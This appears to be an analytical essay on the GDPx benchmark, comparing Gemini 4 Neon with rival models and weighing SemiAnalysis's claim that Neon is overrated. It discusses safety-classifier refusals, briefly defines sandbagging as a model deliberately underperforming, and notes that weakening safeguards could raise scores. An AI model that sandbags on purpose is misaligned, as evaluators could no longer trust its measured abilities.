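| GPT-6.2 Astra | 19.3% | 26 November |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 16.4% | 26 November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | Early November |
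| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | Both |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 10.1% | 26 November |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | Early November |
| Muse Wonder Full | 9.0% | Early November |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.5% | Early November |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.4% | Early November |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.2% | Early November |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.3% | Early November |

Carbon ranked fifth on 26 November, the highest of any model not made by OpenAI or Anthropic. If Opus 5.5's score was unchanged, Opus ranked third or fourth, and another OpenAI or Anthropic model also ranked between Fable 5.2 and Carbon.

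If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, Neon's score has a standard error of about:

√(0.101 × 0.899 ÷ 206) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

This assumes that the domains are equal in size and that Neon passes each task on either all three attempts or none. If its results vary between attempts, averaging them reduces the error, but to no less than about 1.2 points. Unequal domain sizes would increase the error.

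Carbon's lead over Neon is 0.8 points, or fewer than two tasks out of 206. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about four times in five, or about two times in three using the smaller error. Detecting a true difference of this size would take about 23,000 tasks, according to the formula used for paddo's trial. Carbon's higher rank on GDPx is therefore no more meaningful than its lower rank on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

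Opus 5.5's lead over Neon is also weak evidence. It is 1.9 points, or about four tasks, and a gap that large would arise by chance more than half the time.

Astra leads Neon by 9.2 points, or about 19 tasks. Two equally good models would show a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Fable's 6.3-point lead is less certain, because a gap of that size would appear about 6% of the time. The models attempted the same tasks, so the true percentages are probably lower and both leads more secure.

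Neon's ranks on GDPx and the Intelligence Index conflict less than they seem to. Astra and Fable lead both. Neon, Carbon and Opus 5.5 are close together below them on both, and a model in that group can easily place third or sixth by chance. A difference in thinking level is unlikely to explain much of the change in rank, because moving from high to xhigh raised Neon's Intelligence Index score by only about one point.

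Neon's 10.1% would have put it third when GDPx launched, ahead of both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Within four weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had released successors that scored about twice as high, so on this test Neon matched the best models of early November but trailed its rivals' newer ones.

### Cost on GDPx

Kan and colleagues also compared scores with costs and report that OpenAI's models made up the whole Pareto frontier except at the cheapest end, where DeepSeek 4.1 Flash just qualified. A model is on this frontier if no other model does at least as well for less money. Neon was not on it, and DeepSeek's model scored only 5.4% in early November, so at least one OpenAI model must have matched or beaten Neon's score at no greater cost. Artificial Analysis had reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models the day before Neon came out.

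Google had done better at the start of the month, when Carbon was on the frontier. Carbon cost about a third as much per task as Opus 5.5, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a report by the Turkish software site Tamindir. If that figure used Carbon's half-price introductory offer, its cost has since risen to about two thirds of Opus's.

### Refusals and the alternative leaderboard

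Safety classifiers are filters that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. On GDPx, they sometimes stop a model from working on tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and a blocked task normally scores zero. A low score in these domains can therefore mean either that the model lacks the skill or that classifiers blocked its work.

Kan and colleagues call the scores of Astra and Fable "sandbagged" for this reason. In AI safety research, that word usually means a model performs badly on purpose. Here, the company has deliberately limited what the model will do, and the user can usually see that it has refused.

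A refusal can also come from the model itself. SemiAnalysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker classifiers than GPT-6 Astra but refuses some tasks that the older model's classifiers used to block. Switching off the classifiers therefore might not reveal everything Astra can do.

Refusals could lower the overall score substantially. If a model could solve 25% of the tasks in each of the three domains but refused every task, its GDPx score would fall by 3 × 25 ÷ 11 ≈ 6.8 points, which is more than Fable's lead over Neon.

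SemiAnalysis therefore publishes an alternative leaderboard without the three domains. At launch, this was its only difference from the main leaderboard. The 26 November version also gives partial credit in finance and law, to learn more from tasks that almost every model fails outright. This is sensible, but readers now can't tell whether a model moved up because of the missing domains or the new grading, and they can't compare its score with its score at launch.

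SemiAnalysis accepts that either leaderboard could be correct. The main leaderboard is more useful to ordinary customers, because a biologist, for example, gains nothing from an ability that the model refuses to use. The alternative leaderboard is better for judging ability, which is mostly what "overrated" refers to.

Excluding cybersecurity, biology and alignment is very unlikely to put Neon ahead of Astra. Neon's average in the other eight domains can be at most 10.1 × 11 ÷ 8 ≈ 13.9%, and only if it scored zero in the excluded three. For Astra's average in those eight to be that low under the same grading, Astra would need to have scored about 34% across the excluded three. That is far above its overall score, and refusals lower its scores in those three domains.

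If anything, the main leaderboard makes Neon look better than it is. Neon had the highest score in biology, and Kan and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more biology tasks. They gave much the same explanation when Carbon led biology at launch. Google says Neon kept Carbon's protections against severe misuse, so similar refusal rates for the two models would be unsurprising. Google also reported that Neon refused no tasks on Terminal-Bench Science.

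Google's models may also simply be better at biology. If so, Neon's lead should remain when the comparison includes only tasks that every model attempted, whereas a lead caused by refusals should shrink or disappear. However, an average domain has only about 19 tasks, so excluding the refused ones might leave too few to tell.

Fewer refusals are not purely an advantage under either explanation. A model that refuses less often helps researchers with legitimate projects, but it also helps people planning harm. GDPx gives no credit for correctly refusing a dangerous request, so a company could raise its model's score by weakening the safeguards.

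### The argument that Neon is overrated

Kan and colleagues were responding to the enthusiasm for Neon on X, where some users had called it the best model in the world and many were criticizing GPT-6.2 Astra. They call Neon an impressive improvement for Google, but say that Astra and Fable are clearly more intelligent and that Google is still well behind OpenAI and Anthropic in almost every domain they test.

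SemiAnalysis argues that its verdict differs from users' because most influential users don't set problems hard enough to reach the limits of the best models. When several models can all do a job, it says, users judge them by how pleasant they are to work with, and Neon beats Astra on that measure.

SemiAnalysis agrees that OpenAI's newest models are very unpleasant to use. It attributes this to heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and to poor data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. A model trained mainly to succeed at hard tasks might well be unpleasant to work with, but SemiAnalysis is guessing about another company's methods.

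The GDPx scores support only part of this argument. They are good evidence that Astra solves more very hard tasks than Neon, which is enough to refute the claim that Neon is the best model at everything. But they don't measure what users ask Neon to do or why they like it. Testing that part would require sorting users' tasks by difficulty and checking whether the preference for Neon disappears on the hardest ones.

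Whether Neon is overrated also depends on what most people think of it. The Intelligence Index placed it third, and Google quoted that ranking at launch. But if most people think of Neon as a very good model that costs less than the leaders, a close sixth place on GDPx does little to contradict that view.

### The case for Neon

Neon's admirers had made most of their case before SemiAnalysis criticized the model. Zhang (2026), in *给 Gemini 道歉，请自觉排队* (roughly, "Please line up to apologize to Gemini"), reports that many X users had endorsed posts calling Neon "crazy" or saying it had fixed everything people disliked about earlier Gemini models. These posts show that Neon is popular, but they don't measure how well it performs on any particular job.

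Programmers who tested Neon provide better evidence. Copes based his favourable verdict partly on Theo's trial on real projects. Some of that work, such as diagnosing a slow server, is routine for a professional, and SemiAnalysis could fairly reply that Astra might have done it too. But if both models can do a customer's work, the customer has good reason to choose the one that is faster or easier to direct. Pleasantness is part of what that customer is buying, because a model that ignores instructions or writes unreadable explanations wastes its user's time even when its final answer is right.

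Other benchmarks raise a harder problem for the argument. If easier tasks merely hid Astra's greater ability, Astra should tie with Neon on them or lead slightly. On LiveBench 2.0, however, Neon scored 87.4% and Astra 84.9%. A short calculation with odds (successes divided by failures) shows how large the discrepancy is:

odds on GDPx: Astra 19.3 ÷ 80.7 ≈ 0.239, Neon 10.1 ÷ 89.9 ≈ 0.112, a ratio of about 2.1

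expected odds for Astra on LiveBench: 2.1 × 87.4 ÷ 12.6 ≈ 15, or a score of about 94%

Astra fell nine points short of that. Its thinking level, which probably also explains its 17th place on SimpleBench, may have differed between the two tests. The calculation also treats LiveBench scores as plain success rates. Still, the most likely explanation is that the tests measure different abilities, so difficulty alone does not determine how the models rank.

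Law and finance show this disagreement clearly. According to AiSeek, Google says Neon leads two tests of legal and tax work, and Vals AI placed Neon second in finance, less than a point behind Fable. At launch, almost every model scored zero on GDPx's tasks in both fields. These results are compatible, because a model can excel at routine research for a law firm or bank and still fail the hardest problems in the field. Most law firms and banks would care more about the routine work.

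Neon at the high level also leads Artificial Analysis's version of GDP.pdf, the test of long professional documents, with 33.4%. That score is far from 100%, so saturation doesn't explain Neon's success there. But Artificial Analysis described it as in line with the highest it had measured, so the result is better evidence that Neon can match the leaders than that it beats them.

GDPx is also the kind of strictly checked test that O'Shei wanted for comparing Neon with Opus 5.5, and the difference between their results was too small to tell which is better. SemiAnalysis's own data therefore support quite a high opinion of Neon, since Opus 5.5 led the benchmark at the start of the month and its tokens cost a third more than Neon's.

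### SemiAnalysis's failed forecast about Google

SemiAnalysis had been much more negative in the summer. On 5 August, Google changed the leadership of Google DeepMind. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management, and four senior researchers, including Jeff Dean, left to start a company. Two days later, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that DeepMind would fail in the long term and that Google's cloud business, GCP, would succeed.

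Pastor (2026) reported in *DeepMind ya no es un laboratorio frontera* that SemiAnalysis believed DeepMind was no longer one of the frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced models. According to Zhang, the firm pointed to departures from the reinforcement learning team and poor allocation of computing power. It expected Google to keep releasing models but gave the company zero chance of returning to the top of the industry.

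Google announced Argon less than two months later, and at the end of October Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index, which the forecast of zero had ruled out. Zhang reports that Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder and a co-author of the August article, apologized to Google personally after Carbon's evaluation. On 20 November the firm posted a joke apology form to Hassabis on X, with the word "is" crossed out so that the old headline read "Gemini cooked". Hassabis accepted the apology. In its article of 26 November, SemiAnalysis wrote "Clearly we were wrong" about its prediction and said that DeepMind's progress had sped up in recent months.

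In August, SemiAnalysis diagnosed Google's problems better than it forecast what would follow. Google had failed to deliver Gemini 3.5 Pro, and Arthur Douillard, a DeepMind researcher, acknowledged that some of the problems had been real. He said his team had printed the article and kept it on their desks as motivation. But Google had already begun training Gemini 4 by July, as its chief executive had told investors. SemiAnalysis judged the company by its released models, which reflected decisions made many months earlier.

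The recovery has no agreed explanation. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reports that DeepMind's new head credits recursive self-improvement. Zhang gives more weight to the long preparation of Gemini 4 and describes teams that develop the next two generations while another finishes the current one. Both explanations could be true, because AI tools could have made each team faster.

In August, SemiAnalysis denied that Google could return to the top. By late November, it accepted that Google had recovered and disputed only the extent of the recovery. Its admission of the earlier mistake is therefore consistent with its later criticism, though it does not make that criticism right.

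### The authors' interests

SemiAnalysis earns money from its opinions about these companies. According to AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*, it sells subscriptions, financial and industry models for institutions, advisory work and custom projects. Both GDPx articles are for paying subscribers, and the firm is hiring to build a second version of the benchmark. A distinctive benchmark and a verdict that contradicts popular opinion both help attract customers, some of whom may invest in or compete with the companies SemiAnalysis ranks.

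Max Kan and Patel worked on both GDPx articles and on the August forecast, which predicted Gemini's decline. That gave them a reason to welcome results that still placed Google behind. But they also reported Carbon's second place at launch and praised it as the only model close to Opus and Astra, so there is no clear sign that the forecast influenced their scores. Results by domain are available on the benchmark's website.

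The data partners may have a conflict of interest. Kan and colleagues credit recent improvements in specialist benchmarks to start-ups that build reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which AI companies train their models. If any of the 14 partners also sell such tasks to an AI company, that company's models could be better prepared for GDPx, even if they had never seen a test question. A list of the partners' customers would help readers judge how serious this problem is.

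Adam Holter co-wrote the 26 November article, and someone of the same name posted the chart of Neon's thinking levels on X. They are very probably the same person, though whoever posted the chart may not have made it. If they are the same person, Copes's advice to use high and the charge that Neon is overrated are not wholly independent. However, the chart compares Neon only with itself, so a preference for or against Google would have little effect on what it shows about the value of xhigh.
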